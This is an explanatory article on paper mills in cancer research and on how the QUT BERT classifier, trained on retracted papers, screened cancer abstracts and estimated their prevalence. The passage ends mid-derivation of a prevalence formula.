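# Generative AI and the detection of paper-mill cancer research

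## Paper mills and their place in cancer research

A paper mill is a business that produces and sells research manuscripts, or sells places on their author lists. Many of these manuscripts report experiments that nobody carried out. Cancer research is one of the mills' main markets, but nobody had a large-scale estimate of how much of the cancer literature came from them until Scancar, Byrne and colleagues published *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* in The BMJ in January 2026. They trained a program on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill products, then ran it on 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The program flagged 261,245 of them, just under 10%, because their wording was statistically similar to that of the retracted papers, which does not establish that they are fraudulent.

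This program, the QUT classifier (named after Queensland University of Technology in Australia, where one of the authors works), relies on the mills' habit of reusing text. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products, can supply new text on request at very little cost. Whether detection by wording can still work after that change depends a good deal on how the mills have worked up to now.

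### What a mill sells, and to whom

Some customers buy a single author position on a finished manuscript. Others buy a data set to write up themselves, or a complete manuscript for an existing team, according to *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations* (Byrne, Park and colleagues, 2022), a review of what is known or suspected about the trade. *How to fight fake papers* (Wittau and Seifert, 2024) reports that the price depends on the author position and on the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal. First and last place cost the most, and the price rises again once a journal has accepted the paper, an editor-in-chief writes in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*. The mill often submits the manuscript as well. Some mills sell extras such as peer review, citations from their other products, and help with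 correspondence after publication, according to *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024).

Anna Abalkina, a researcher in Berlin, linked 434 papers to one Russia-based mill and valued the authorship slots it had offered for sale between 2019 and 2021 at $6.5 million, according to a summary by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. That figure is the total asking price, so the mill may have earned less. She later raised her count to about 450 papers, with more than 800 authors from 300 universities.

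Buyers tend to be people who must publish but can't realistically do the research. The standard example is hospital doctors, whose time and training go to patients but who in some systems need a set number of papers to get or keep a post. Egypt requires candidates for a full professorship to have at least five publications in two years, according to Popular Science's *Fake papers are contaminating the world's scientific literature*, a six-month investigation by the journalist Frederik Joelving and the computer scientists Cyril Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac. Some institutions also pay cash for each publication, which buyers can use to pay a mill.

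In March 2022 Byrne and colleagues found 204 retraction notices for cancer papers that mentioned a paper mill, an undisclosed third party or the sale of the article. All 204 papers came from China, and 186 had authors at hospitals. But about three quarters of the notices belonged to mass retractions, and two journals accounted for more than half, so the numbers partly reflect which editors investigated.

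### How one manuscript becomes many

Writing each fake from nothing would be slow, so mills appear to work from templates. A template is a reusable manuscript skeleton in which only the details change. Take a gene-knockdown study, in which researchers silence one gene in cancer cells growing in a dish and watch what happens to the cells. An invented title for such a paper might have three slots:

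*Knockdown of [gene] inhibits the proliferation and invasion of [cancer] cells through the [name] pathway*

With two made-up genes, the slots could fill like this:

- *Knockdown of ZKT4 inhibits the proliferation and invasion of gastric cancer cells through the AKT pathway*
- *Knockdown of VOB2 inhibits the proliferation and invasion of osteosarcoma cells through the Wnt pathway*

The abstract, methods and figure legends can follow in the same way. Byrne, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes*, call this a "theme and variations" model, in which the gene is the theme and each cancer type is a variation. They suggest that the fraud is hard to spot if the mill sells each variation to a different group of authors and sends it to a different journal at about the same time, because no editor sees two of them together and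 no author's name connects them. When a researcher splits one real study into several thin papers, the shared author names make them easier to connect.

Templates can extend to the data. The integrity sleuth Elisabeth Bik described a case in Science Integrity Digest's *The Octopaper* (2020). Two papers had identical values in their tables, so she searched Google Scholar for those values and found six more papers. The eight papers covered different cancers and came from seven hospitals in different Chinese cities, with no authors in common. All eight had nearly the same survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive over time. Coincidence is a poor explanation, because unrelated groups of patients with different diseases do not die on the same schedule.

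### Why laboratory cancer research is exposed

Pressure to publish exists in every field, but molecular cancer research stands out for its supply of topics. Humans have about 40,000 genes, including those that do not code for proteins, and most have received little attention. Publications still concentrate on genes that were already popular before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003, according to *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*. A mill can claim to fill a gap in the literature with a short paper on any neglected gene, then do the same for each cancer type. Combining 40,000 genes with ten cancer types would give 400,000 versions of the title above, without changing the third slot.

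The data are also easy to invent. A graph of cell growth needs only plausible numbers, and Byrne and colleagues (2019) point out that somebody can type these into Excel. Pictures of stained cells or protein bands could come from a bank of stock images. A mill can skip finding funding, getting ethical approval, buying reagents and repeating experiments, all of which a real laboratory has to do. In *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences*, Park, West and colleagues (2022) think mass production of fake gene papers could be quicker and cheaper than real research "by orders of magnitude". They inferred this rather than measured it, since no mill has disclosed its accounts.

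Few people are also qualified to catch the fakes. An editor can find many expert reviewers for a paper on a gene that thousands of papers have covered, but very few for one on a gene with only a dozen. A reviewer who knows only the general techniques will see standard experiments in a standard order. The growing volume of publishing makes the shortage worse. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), from the publishers' trade association STM, puts the 2025 output at 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers, up from 4.4 million in 2020.

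### How Jennifer Byrne noticed

Jennifer Byrne, a molecular oncologist at the University of Sydney and later a co-author of the BMJ study, connected these facts. She was in the team that first reported one of the neglected genes, TPD52L2, in 1998. Roughly one paper a year on the gene followed. Then, in 2014 and 2015, five appeared in less than twelve months. Each described silencing the gene in a different cancer (breast, stomach, brain, liver and mouth), and the five teams had no members in common.

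Byrne and Labbé compared the five in detail in *Striking similarities between publications from China describing single gene knockdown experiments* (2016). The figures showed the same experiments in nearly the same order. More seriously, some of the papers had the wrong control. A knockdown experiment treats cells with a short piece of RNA that matches the target gene, and compares them with cells that received an RNA matching no human gene. Several papers listed a sequence that matches TPD52L2 as this control. In one case, the same sequence served as both the treatment and the control yet produced opposite results, which could not have happened in the experiment as described.

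In *When Researchers Sound the Alarm on Problematic Papers*, Williams (2021) recounts how Byrne then searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, one Saturday evening and found about a dozen more papers of the same kind. "I just sat there and cried," Byrne recalled. She and Labbé eventually listed 48 similar papers, 30 of which had the same wrong control.

Byrne and Labbé also measured the similarity of the text, on a scale where 0 means that two papers use the same words equally often and 1 means that they share no words. Papers from one ordinary journal in the field had an average distance of 0.65. Among 15 of the suspect papers the average was 0.44, lower than 99% of the distances in the ordinary sample. They had picked those 15 partly because they looked alike, so a low average was expected, but the result still showed that a computer could detect the resemblance from word counts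 alone, which matters for the detectors that came later.

None of this proved that a mill was involved. The best direct evidence was in the retraction notice for one of the five papers, where the journal reported that the authors said they had outsourced the experiments to a biotechnology company. The only reason given in a second notice, reproduced by Retraction Watch (2017), was a misidentified cell line. By early 2019, journals had retracted 17 papers after Byrne and Labbé wrote to editors. Byrne had closed her cancer laboratory in 2017 because there were so many fake papers about the genes she studied.

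### Retractions, PubPeer and tortured phrases

A retraction is a journal's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The non-profit group Retraction Watch keeps a public database of retractions, which had more than 64,000 entries by June 2025. Its staff record a reason for each retraction, such as "Paper Mill". They rely on what the publisher chooses to disclose, so the strength of the evidence behind that label varies.

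Suspicion usually becomes public earlier, on PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on a published paper, even anonymously. Steven Zielske, a cancer researcher in Detroit, used it in 2020. He and a colleague had failed to confirm a paper linking a little-known molecule, SNHG1, to a chemical pathway they were studying in prostate cancer, and he noticed that two of its graphs, for different cell lines, were identical. The journal retracted the paper. Zielske went through about 150 other papers on SNHG1 and cancer and judged that most looked fake. A reviewer had already turned down his first grant application on the molecule because these papers made the field seem "crowded".

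That journal acted fairly quickly, which is unusual. Byrne, Labbé, Cabanac and others found wrong sequences in 712 gene papers, 97% of which had not been corrected when the researchers checked.

Fraud can also leave traces in a paper's wording. Some fraudsters copy a real paper and run it through software that swaps words for synonyms, so that a plagiarism checker finds no match. The software does not recognise technical terms, so "breast cancer" can come out as "bosom peril". Sleuths call these tortured phrases. Cabanac's Problematic Paper Screener searches about 130 million papers for them every week, along with other clues. A tortured phrase is strong evidence that somebody disguised a text, because no oncologist would write one, but searching for them catches only mills that use this clumsy method.

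### Estimates of scale before 2026

Three figures come up again and again, and they count different things.

Adam Day, whose London company Clear Skies sells software for spotting paper-mill work, estimated that about 3% of biology and medicine papers published in 2022 came from mills. His figure across all fields was up to 2%, and he thought the figure for cancer might be much higher. These estimates depend on what the software can recognise, and Day has said that any new estimate would be higher with better detection.

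The range of 2% to 46% comes from a 2022 report by COPE and STM, based on about 53,000 manuscripts submitted to six publishers. The two figures are the lowest and highest shares of suspect manuscripts at individual journals, not a margin of error around one average. They cover submissions, many of which no journal published. According to the passage quoted in Plagiarism Today's *Paper Mills*, the share was near 2% at most journals but rose sharply at those that had already accepted papers from mills. Mills also send the same manuscript to several journals at once, so a single fake may be counted more than once.

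The third figure is nearly 11,000, the number of papers that the publisher Wiley retracted over two years from Hindawi, a company it had bought. Wiley also closed 19 journals. The retracted papers were suspected of coming from mills and covered many subjects besides cancer. They show how badly mills can compromise one publisher, but they are little help in estimating the rate elsewhere.

There was less evidence on cancer alone. The *International Journal of Cancer* estimated in 2021 that up to 10% of its submissions showed signs of coming from a paper mill. Byrne has said that more than half of published papers on non-coding RNA in cancer are fake. She knows that literature better than almost anyone, but her figure is an impression rather than a count.

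### Terms for judging a detector

A better count requires a detector, and three terms help describe how well one works. Prevalence is the true share of paper-mill papers in a body of literature. Sensitivity is the share of paper-mill papers that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of genuine papers that it leaves unflagged. If 100 of 1,000 papers come from mills, prevalence is 10%. A detector that flags 80 of those 100 has a sensitivity of 80%, and if it leaves 855 of the 900 genuine papers unflagged, its specificity is 95%.

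In this field, the phrase "language model" also covers two different tools, one that sorts text and one that writes it. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is of the first kind. After training on labelled examples, it scores how well a passage fits a class, such as "resembles paper-mill text". The QUT classifier uses BERT and cannot write an abstract. A large language model such as ChatGPT answers a request by producing text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. It can write an abstract in seconds, even for an experiment that never took place.

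## How the QUT classifier reads a title and abstract

The QUT classifier gives each title and abstract a similarity score between 0 and 1, and flags the paper if the score is above a set threshold. BERT calculates this score, but the score's meaning depends mostly on the papers the team chose as examples.

In a press release, QUT (2026) credits the tool to Adrian Barnett, a professor there, and an international team. Barnett is the paper's corresponding author, and the first author is Baptiste Scancar, who is based in Rennes, France. On 3 September 2025, the team posted an early version on bioRxiv, a site for biology papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. It was called *Revealing the paper mill iceberg* and already had the headline figure of 9.87%, according to OncLive's *Concerns Escalate About the Fundamental Integrity of Scientific Peer-Reviewed Literature* (2025).

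### The retracted papers

The examples of paper-mill work come from the Retraction Watch database. Among the retracted papers that also appear in PubMed, 5,657 had "Paper Mill" as a reason for retraction, and 2,270 of these were cancer papers. Scancar and colleagues excluded 68 because the journal had replaced the original text with the retraction notice. A model trained on those would have learned to recognise retraction notices, which would not help it find fake papers that have not been retracted.

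The remaining 2,202 papers date from 2007 to 2024, with a peak in 2022. Wiley published the most of any company, through Hindawi. MicroRNAs and long non-coding RNAs, which regulate genes but do not code for proteins, come up often in the titles, as does lung cancer.

The training data includes only paper mills that have had papers retracted. The classifier can recognise another mill's work only where the wording resembles that of one of these mills.

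### The controls

Training the model also requires examples of genuine papers, which are harder to collect because journals announce when a paper is fake but nobody certifies that one is real. A random sample of cancer papers would include some undetected paper-mill papers, and labelling them "genuine" would train the model to let similar papers through. The team therefore took its 2,202 controls from sources where it expected few fakes.

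| Controls | Share | Reason for choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| 101 papers from Chinese institutions in *Cell*, *Cancer Cell*, *Molecular Cell* and *The EMBO Journal* | 5% | To stop the model from treating the English of Chinese authors as a sign of fraud |
| 600 of the most cited cancer papers from Taiwan | 28% | Taiwan is mostly Mandarin-speaking, but only one of its cancer papers has a recorded paper-mill retraction |
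| Random cancer papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway | 33% | These countries have no recorded paper-mill retractions in cancer research |
| Random papers from the same four journals, by authors in other countries | 33% | The team used high-impact journals as a stand-in for quality |

The team also looked up every control on PubPeer by hand in June 2025 and removed any paper with a reported problem. However, a paper with no comments may just be one that nobody has examined. The team describes the controls as proxies for quality research and does not claim to have verified them.

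The controls include 701 papers from China and Taiwan because so many of the retracted papers come from Chinese institutions. With only Nordic and American controls, the model could have separated the two classes by their English alone. The Chinese and Taiwanese controls make that shortcut less useful, though Scancar and colleagues accept that some risk of bias remains.

The controls also differ from the mill papers in ways unrelated to honesty. A paper in *Cell* usually reports years of work by a large team, and professional editors have gone over its abstract. A typical mill paper describes a few standard experiments on one gene. An honest but routine gene study from a small hospital laboratory falls between the two, and the training set has few such papers. This probably makes the two classes easier to tell apart in training than among submissions to an ordinary journal.

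### Training, tuning and testing

The team divided the 4,404 papers into three sets, keeping the two classes equal in each (to within one paper):

- **Training:** 1,541 mill papers and 1,541 controls, from which the model learned.
- **Tuning:** 385 mill papers and 386 controls, for choosing the training settings. The team tried 150 combinations of settings and kept one final model.
- **Testing:** 276 mill papers and 275 controls, which the model had not met before.

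The team put each paper entirely in one set, so no abstract was split between training and testing. But a random split can put papers made from the same template in both sets. If a mill sold ten variations on one manuscript, seven might end up in training and one in testing, and that one would be easy to classify. A good test result therefore shows that the model recognises templates like those in its training data, but is weaker evidence that it recognises unfamiliar ones. The team also tested the model on 3,094 suspected mill papers that integrity sleuths had listed, and on 3,100 new controls.

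### Fine-tuning BERT

BERT's developers first trained it on a large body of general text, mainly English Wikipedia and a collection of books. They hid about 15% of the words and adjusted the model's roughly 110 million parameters (the numbers inside it) until it could fill in the gaps well. The trained parameters captured which words tend to go together, but the model could not yet tell paper-mill papers from genuine ones.

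BERT first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word like "cancer" is one token, while a rare gene name may be split into several. Each token becomes a list of 768 numbers. Twelve layers of calculation then revise each list based on the other tokens, so the word "expression" gets different numbers in "gene expression" and "facial expression".

To turn this into a classifier, Scancar and colleagues added what is known as a classification head, a small final layer that converts BERT's numbers into a probability. In the standard arrangement, the head computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that represent the whole sentence. Call that sum *z*. The probability is then

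*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

so a *z* of 0 gives 0.5, a *z* of 2 gives 0.88 and a *z* of −2 gives 0.12.

Fine-tuning means continuing BERT's training on a specific task, here with sentences labelled "paper mill" or "control". For each sentence, the training program compares *p* with the label and computes a penalty. For a sentence from a mill paper, the usual penalty is −ln(*p*), which is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 if *p* is 0.2. For a control, it is −ln(1 − *p*). The program then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set. If a word such as *knockdown* helps to separate the classes, the parameters shift to make use of it, without anyone writing a rule about that word.

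### One sentence at a time

BERT can take at most 512 tokens at once and cuts off the rest. Many abstracts would fit, but long ones full of gene names and measurements would lose their endings, where the conclusions are. The team avoided this by splitting each title and abstract into sentences and giving BERT one at a time. They had already removed journal-specific formatting, which the model could otherwise have used to identify where a paper came from.

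In training, every sentence gets the same label as its paper. This is crude, because mill papers contain plenty of harmless sentences. "Gastric cancer is a common cause of cancer death" could appear in any paper on the disease, but it counts as a paper-mill sentence if it comes from a retracted one.

Training works reasonably well even when the same kind of sentence appears in both mill papers and controls. If it appears *a* times in mill papers and *b* times in controls, the output with the lowest total penalty is *a* / (*a* + *b*). A sentence that is equally common in both should get about 0.5, which isn't evidence either way. A stock phrase that appears 90 times in mill papers and 10 times in controls should get about 0.9.

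That 0.9 overstates the chance that a paper containing the phrase is fake, because half of the training papers came from mills and the real share is surely much lower. If the real share were 10%, genuine papers would outnumber fake ones by nine to one. That would exactly cancel the nine-to-one odds behind the 0.9, leaving a 50% chance that the paper was fake. The QUT paper mentions calibration, which means adjusting the scores to match real frequencies, only as future work.

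To score a whole paper, the program averages the probabilities of all its sentences, including the title:

*P* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

An average gives each sentence the same weight, whatever its length or position. The team also tried a method that accounted for sentence order, but it did no better, so they kept the average.

Nine sentences at 0.8 each have an average of 0.8. Treating each sentence as separate evidence and multiplying their odds of four to one would give odds of more than 260,000 to one. That would be far too high, because sentences from one template are not independent.

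### A worked example

This example uses the invented gene ZKT4 again, now with an eight-sentence abstract. The probabilities are illustrative and did not come from the real model.

| | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Knockdown of ZKT4 inhibits the proliferation and invasion of gastric cancer cells through the AKT pathway | 0.97 |
| 1 | Gastric cancer is one of the most common cancers worldwide. | 0.62 |
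| 2 | However, the role of ZKT4 in gastric cancer remains unclear. | 0.88 |
| 3 | We measured ZKT4 expression in 60 pairs of tumour and normal tissue. | 0.84 |
| 4 | High ZKT4 expression correlated with shorter survival. | 0.81 |
| 5 | Knockdown of ZKT4 inhibited proliferation, migration and invasion. | 0.96 |
| 6 | We excluded five patients from the survival analysis because they had received chemotherapy before surgery. | 0.21 |
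| 7 | Knockdown also reduced the level of phosphorylated AKT. | 0.79 |
| 8 | ZKT4 may be a novel therapeutic target in gastric cancer. | 0.92 |

The nine probabilities add up to 7.00, so the average is 7.00 / 9, or 0.78.

Whether the classifier flags the paper depends on the threshold. Scancar and colleagues set theirs to favour specificity, accepting that they would miss some mill papers to keep false alarms rare. They do not give the value in the main text of their article. The classifier would flag this paper at an invented threshold of 0.70 but not at one of 0.80.

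Sentence 6 contains the kind of awkward detail that a real study produces and a template usually lacks. Without it, the average would be 0.85, and the classifier would flag the paper at either threshold.

Averaging also protects genuine papers that contain a cliché. If one sentence scored 0.97 and the other eight scored 0.15, the average would be only 0.24.

### From one abstract to 2.6 million

A low false-alarm rate matters because there are so many papers. If nine in ten of the 2.6 million are genuine, each percentage point added to that rate means about 24,000 more genuine papers are flagged.

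The team assembled this collection from PubMed, which held more than 38 million papers when the team downloaded it in March 2025. They removed papers whose abstracts were missing, cut short, not in English, or unusually short or long, and then papers published before 1999 or after 2024. They also excluded literature reviews and clinical trials. Mills may sell those too, but the team expects them to follow different templates, which would need separate models. These exclusions left 17.4 million papers.

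A search of titles and abstracts for about 40 terms then picked out the cancer papers. It matched parts of words as well as whole ones, so "sarcoma" also caught "osteosarcoma". The study acknowledges that the search let in some papers that are not about cancer. "Tumor", for example, would match any paper on tumor necrosis factor, a protein often studied in arthritis research.

The collection still included the 3,853 papers the team had used for training and tuning. About half were mill papers. These make up less than 1% of the papers eventually flagged, so they hardly affect the total.

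### What the classifier has no access to

The team used only titles and abstracts because these are free to obtain, while the full text is often behind a paywall. This excluded nearly all the evidence that Byrne and Labbé found in the knockdown papers. The classifier can't check whether a control sequence matches a human gene, or whether a survival curve or a picture of cells has appeared before. It also has no information about the authors, their institutions or the journal, except what the wording reveals.

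The classifier scores each abstract alone, using parameters fixed during training, whereas Byrne and Labbé compared papers with each other. An editor therefore gets a number but no matching paper to compare.

No one can say exactly which features produced the number, because the signal is spread across millions of parameters and no single one stands for "template phrase" or "vague conclusion". The sentence scores help somewhat. In the worked example, they show that the title raised the average and sentence 6 lowered it, but not why. The title might score highly because of its grammar, its mention of gastric cancer, or the combination. Researchers can test such guesses by changing one word at a time and rerunning the model, but outsiders can't do this with the QUT classifier because the team has not released it.

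*Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct* (Bless, Waldis and colleagues, 2025) compared retracted and non-retracted papers and found that the retracted ones had distinctive phrase patterns and repeated words more often. That fits the idea that paper mills use templates, though it doesn't prove that BERT relies on the same patterns.

### Other models the team tried

The team compared BERT with five of its relatives. RoBERTa has nearly the same design but was trained longer on more text. BioBERT and PubMedBERT were trained on biomedical papers, where words such as "apoptosis" are much more common than in general text. Longformer and Clinical Longformer can take about eight times as many tokens as BERT, enough for a whole abstract at once.

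Scancar and colleagues chose plain BERT because it performed well and needed fairly little computing power. Their choice suggests that the classifier relies mostly on the ordinary phrasing of single sentences, since larger or more specialised models should have had a clear advantage if specialist vocabulary or the flow of the whole abstract mattered much. They add that they tried only a limited set of configurations and that a method needing less computing power might work just as well.

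### Other ways to predict a retraction

The basic design predates the QUT classifier. In 2023 Razis and colleagues used a BERT model to sort titles and abstracts by whether a paper mill or an AI system had produced them, according to *Automated Detection of Fake Biomedical Papers*. The model found all the fake papers in its test, and 94% of the papers it flagged were fake. The best models that Bless and colleagues tested also did well on paper-mill articles.

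Fletcher and Stevenson (2025), in *Predicting retracted research*, got much weaker results from a stricter comparison. They paired each retracted paper with a random unretracted paper from the same journal and year, for a total of 9,028 papers from 2000 to 2020. BERT classified 61% of the test papers correctly, where chance would give 50%. The best of their 14 models, a version of Meta's large language model Llama 3.2, reached 68%. The QUT classifier reached 91% on its own test set.

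Matching by journal probably explains part of this gap. When both papers come from the same journal, a model can't use house style or the general standard of the work to tell them apart. The QUT controls come largely from elite journals and Nordic institutions, so the classifier can use those differences.

But the two studies differ in other ways. Fletcher and Stevenson included papers from every field and retractions for every reason, and an honest mistake in a calculation doesn't show in the abstract. Their dataset also ends in 2020, before the peak in paper-mill retractions. They adjusted only the last layers of BERT, which limited how much the model could adapt. Pairing mill papers with genuine cancer papers from the same journals and years would show how much of the QUT classifier's accuracy depends on its choice of controls.

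Fletcher and Stevenson also removed one type of information at a time from their simpler models to see what mattered. The abstract turned out to be the least useful, but this is weak evidence against a method based on abstracts, because average accuracy was between 64.1% and 65.5% whatever they removed.

Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, instead used a large language model that gives a written reason for each verdict. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 10,000 biomedical papers, about a quarter of them retracted. The model receives the title and abstract, along with the authors' citation record, the average citations of their institutions and the journal's ranking.

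Pub-Guard-LLM averaged an F1 score of 76.2 over five test sets, four of which covered cancers that were absent from its training. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of flagged papers that really were retracted, and a perfect score is 100. The best BERT-type classifier in the comparison scored 66.9.

Most of that advantage came from reputation data. Without the information on authors, institutions and journals, Pub-Guard-LLM scored 66.5, about the same as a BERT-type model less than a twentieth of its size. The reputation data also made Pub-Guard-LLM less fair. A separate bias-detection program found signs of bias against lower-ranked journals in 1,011 of 2,192 papers. The QUT classifier avoids this problem because it does not use reputation data.

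Pub-Guard-LLM's written explanations may not give the features that led to its verdict on a paper. Chen and colleagues gave a larger language model papers whose status they already knew and, for the retracted ones, told it to make "a firm case" for retraction. Pub-Guard-LLM then learned to write in the same way, so it is practised at giving plausible reasons for a verdict. The evaluation does not settle whether those reasons are the real ones, because GPT-4o and three doctors judged qualities such as relevance and coherence, which an explanation can have without describing how the model reached its answer.

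## How accurate the classifier is and what a flag means

In both of its tests, the QUT classifier caught 87% of the paper-mill papers and flagged few of the controls. If it did as well on the whole cancer literature, between 7% and 10% of cancer papers would come from mills, which is close to the 9.87% it flagged. The false-alarm rate is the weakest part of that estimate, because the team measured it mostly on papers from elite journals and Nordic institutions. About two thirds of the flagged papers come from China, and the tests included no ordinary, honest Chinese papers.

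### The two tests

Scancar and colleagues tested the classifier on two sets of papers. The internal test used the retracted papers and controls they had set aside from the training pool. The external test used papers from the integrity sleuths' list, which is based on manipulated images, and new controls.

| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Mill papers flagged (sensitivity) | 239 of 276 (87%) | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) |
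| Controls left unflagged (specificity) | 263 of 275 (96%) | 3,073 of 3,100 (99%) |
| All papers classified correctly (accuracy) | 502 of 551 (91%) | 5,771 of 6,194 (93%) |

The classifier's sensitivity was the same on both lists of mill papers, even though the lists differ. The sleuths' papers peak in 2019 and 2020, earlier than the retracted ones, and more of them come from Springer Nature than from Wiley. The sleuths also had evidence from images, which the classifier never receives. So the classifier probably learned something more general than the habits of the mills that supplied Hindawi.

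The external test is still less independent than it sounds. MicroRNAs, long non-coding RNAs and lung cancer are common subjects on both lists, so the same mills may have supplied papers to both. Researchers can also manipulate images without help from a mill. Both lists contain only papers that somebody has caught. If a mill writes well enough to get past editors and sleuths, its papers would be on neither list, and the classifier would probably catch fewer than 87% of them.

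The classifier also did worse on older mill papers. Of the 433 it missed across the two tests, 12% dated from 2014 and 13% from 2015, although those years made up only 3% and 5% of all the test papers. It must therefore have missed at least a fifth of the mill papers from 2014. If it did equally badly on the rest of the literature from those years, the rise in flagged papers over time is somewhat steeper than the real rise in mill papers.

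### What the 91% measures

QUT's January 2026 press release wrongly states that the model "correctly identified suspicious papers 91 per cent of the time". The 91% is accuracy, the share of all papers in the internal test, both mill papers and controls, that the classifier labelled correctly. It caught 87% of the suspicious papers. The release also describes the test papers as "verified examples", but the team only presumed that the controls were genuine.

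The two percentages are close because half of the test papers came from mills. With equal numbers in each class, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy can be badly misleading in a real collection of papers. If 10% of the papers come from mills, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate but catches no mill papers.

In the internal test, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of 275 controls, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The overall error rate of 9% is higher because it counts all 49 mistakes, including 37 mill papers that the classifier missed. In the external test, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%.

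### Papers with suspect reagents

The team also ran the classifier on 873 cancer papers in which other researchers had found suspect reagents or cell lines. Abstracts almost never include nucleotide sequences, so the classifier could not have used the errors themselves.

The classifier flagged 425 of 567 papers (75%) from Park, West and colleagues' list of wrong nucleotide sequences. It flagged 130 of 193 (67%) from a list by Oste and colleagues (2024) of papers using cell lines whose identity nobody can verify. The remaining 113 papers came from two high-impact journals, *Molecular Cancer* and *Oncogene*, where Pathmendra and colleagues (2024) had checked the sequences. The classifier flagged 75 of those (66%). Across all three groups, it flagged about 72%.

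Scancar and colleagues do not treat this as a measure of sensitivity, because an honest laboratory can also use a wrong sequence, for instance by copying it from an earlier paper. They expected the classifier to flag most of the 873 papers but not all.

The result is good evidence that the classifier picks up more than style, though it is hard to say how much more. It flagged 72% of the 873 papers with suspect reagents and 9.87% of cancer research as a whole, but the comparison isn't fair because the 873 are mostly laboratory papers on genes and cell lines, which the classifier flags more than other kinds. A fairer comparison would use papers with correct reagents on the same subjects, from the same countries and journals, but the study has no such group. Even among Chinese cancer papers, though, the classifier flagged only 36%, half the rate for the papers with suspect reagents.

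### What the screening found

The 95% confidence interval around the 9.87% is narrow, from 9.83% to 9.90%, but it covers only chance variation from sampling. There was hardly any of that because the team screened the entire collection. The interval doesn't account for the classifier's errors, which matter much more.

The share of flagged papers rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 16% in 2022, according to QUT. It then levelled off.

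Countries differ enormously. Scancar and colleagues sorted papers by the location of the first author's institution:

| Country | Flagged papers | All cancer papers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 177,907 | 497,672 | 36% |
| Iran | 6,801 | 33,935 | 20% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1,607 | 10,308 | 16% |
| Egypt | 2,229 | 14,618 | 15% |
| Pakistan | 883 | 6,578 | 13% |
| Malaysia | 870 | 6,615 | 13% |

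The United States had the second-highest number of flagged papers, 10,511, but they made up only 2% of its cancer research. China accounted for 68% of all flagged papers. In the rest of the world, the classifier flagged 3.9% of cancer papers.

The classifier flagged 67% of the cancer papers in Verduci Editore's journal *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, the highest share for any publisher. International Scientific Literature followed with 45%, E-Century with 44% and Spandidos with 38%. The largest publishers had shares of only around 10%, but they publish so much that Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley together account for about 108,000 flagged papers, two in five of the total.

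Stomach cancer had the highest share of papers flagged as similar to retracted ones, at 22%, followed by bone cancer at 21% and liver cancer at 20%. Breast, skin, prostate and blood cancers had the lowest shares. The share varied even more by research area. More than 10% of papers in cancer biology, treatment and diagnosis were flagged, compared with under 2% in epidemiology, end-of-life care and health policy.

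The team attributes part of the result for stomach and liver cancer to how common these diseases are in China. It also notes that stomach and liver cancer account for 25% and 15% of all misidentified cell lines, which are lines whose cells are mislabelled. Some of those lines appear almost only in papers from Chinese institutions. That could mean mills favour these subjects, or that laboratories studying them share bad cell lines, but the flags can't show which.

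In the top 10% of journals by impact factor, the classifier flagged almost no papers from the early 2000s. By 2022, it flagged 3,383 of the 28,991 cancer papers in these journals (11.7%).

### How likely a flagged paper is to come from a mill

An editor can use the classifier's positive predictive value, the share of flagged papers that really come from mills, to judge how likely a flagged paper is to be a mill product. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't give this figure, because it also depends on how common mill papers are.

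Take 1,000 cancer papers and suppose that 100 of them come from mills. With a sensitivity of 87%, the classifier flags 87 of the 100. With a specificity of 96%, it also flags 4% of the 900 genuine papers, which is 36. That makes 123 flagged papers, and 87 of them come from mills, so the positive predictive value is 87 / 123, or 71%. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

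Scancar and colleagues make the same calculation with the same assumptions and get about 0.7. They conclude that around 30% of flagged papers would be false positives and that nobody should decide a paper's origin from the classifier alone.

Their 10% and the choice of 96% over 99% are both assumptions. The next table shows how much the answer changes with each, keeping sensitivity at 87%. It also gives the share of all papers the classifier would flag in each case.

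| True prevalence | Predictive value at 96% specificity | Share flagged | Predictive value at 99% specificity | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 6.5% | 73% | 3.6% |
| 7% | 62% | 9.8% | 87% | 7.0% |
| 10% | 71% | 12.3% | 91% | 9.6% |
| 20% | 84% | 20.6% | 96% | 18.2% |

The 3% in the top row is Adam Day's estimate for biology and medicine. If that rate also applied to cancer research and specificity were 96%, most flagged papers would be genuine. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), Byrne told a US House of Representatives hearing in July 2022 that nearly 6% of 12,000 cancer papers screened had errors. That error rate doesn't measure the prevalence of fake papers, since honest papers can contain errors and fake ones may not, but it makes a prevalence well above 3% plausible.

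### Correcting the 9.87%

The team calculated its predictive value of 0.7 by assuming that 10% of papers came from mills and that specificity was 96%. Under those assumptions, the classifier should have flagged 12.3% of the literature, but it flagged 9.87%, so the assumptions don't quite fit the team's own screening result.

It is better to work backwards from the 9.87%. The flagged share is made up of mill papers that the classifier catches and genuine papers that it flags by mistake:

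flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

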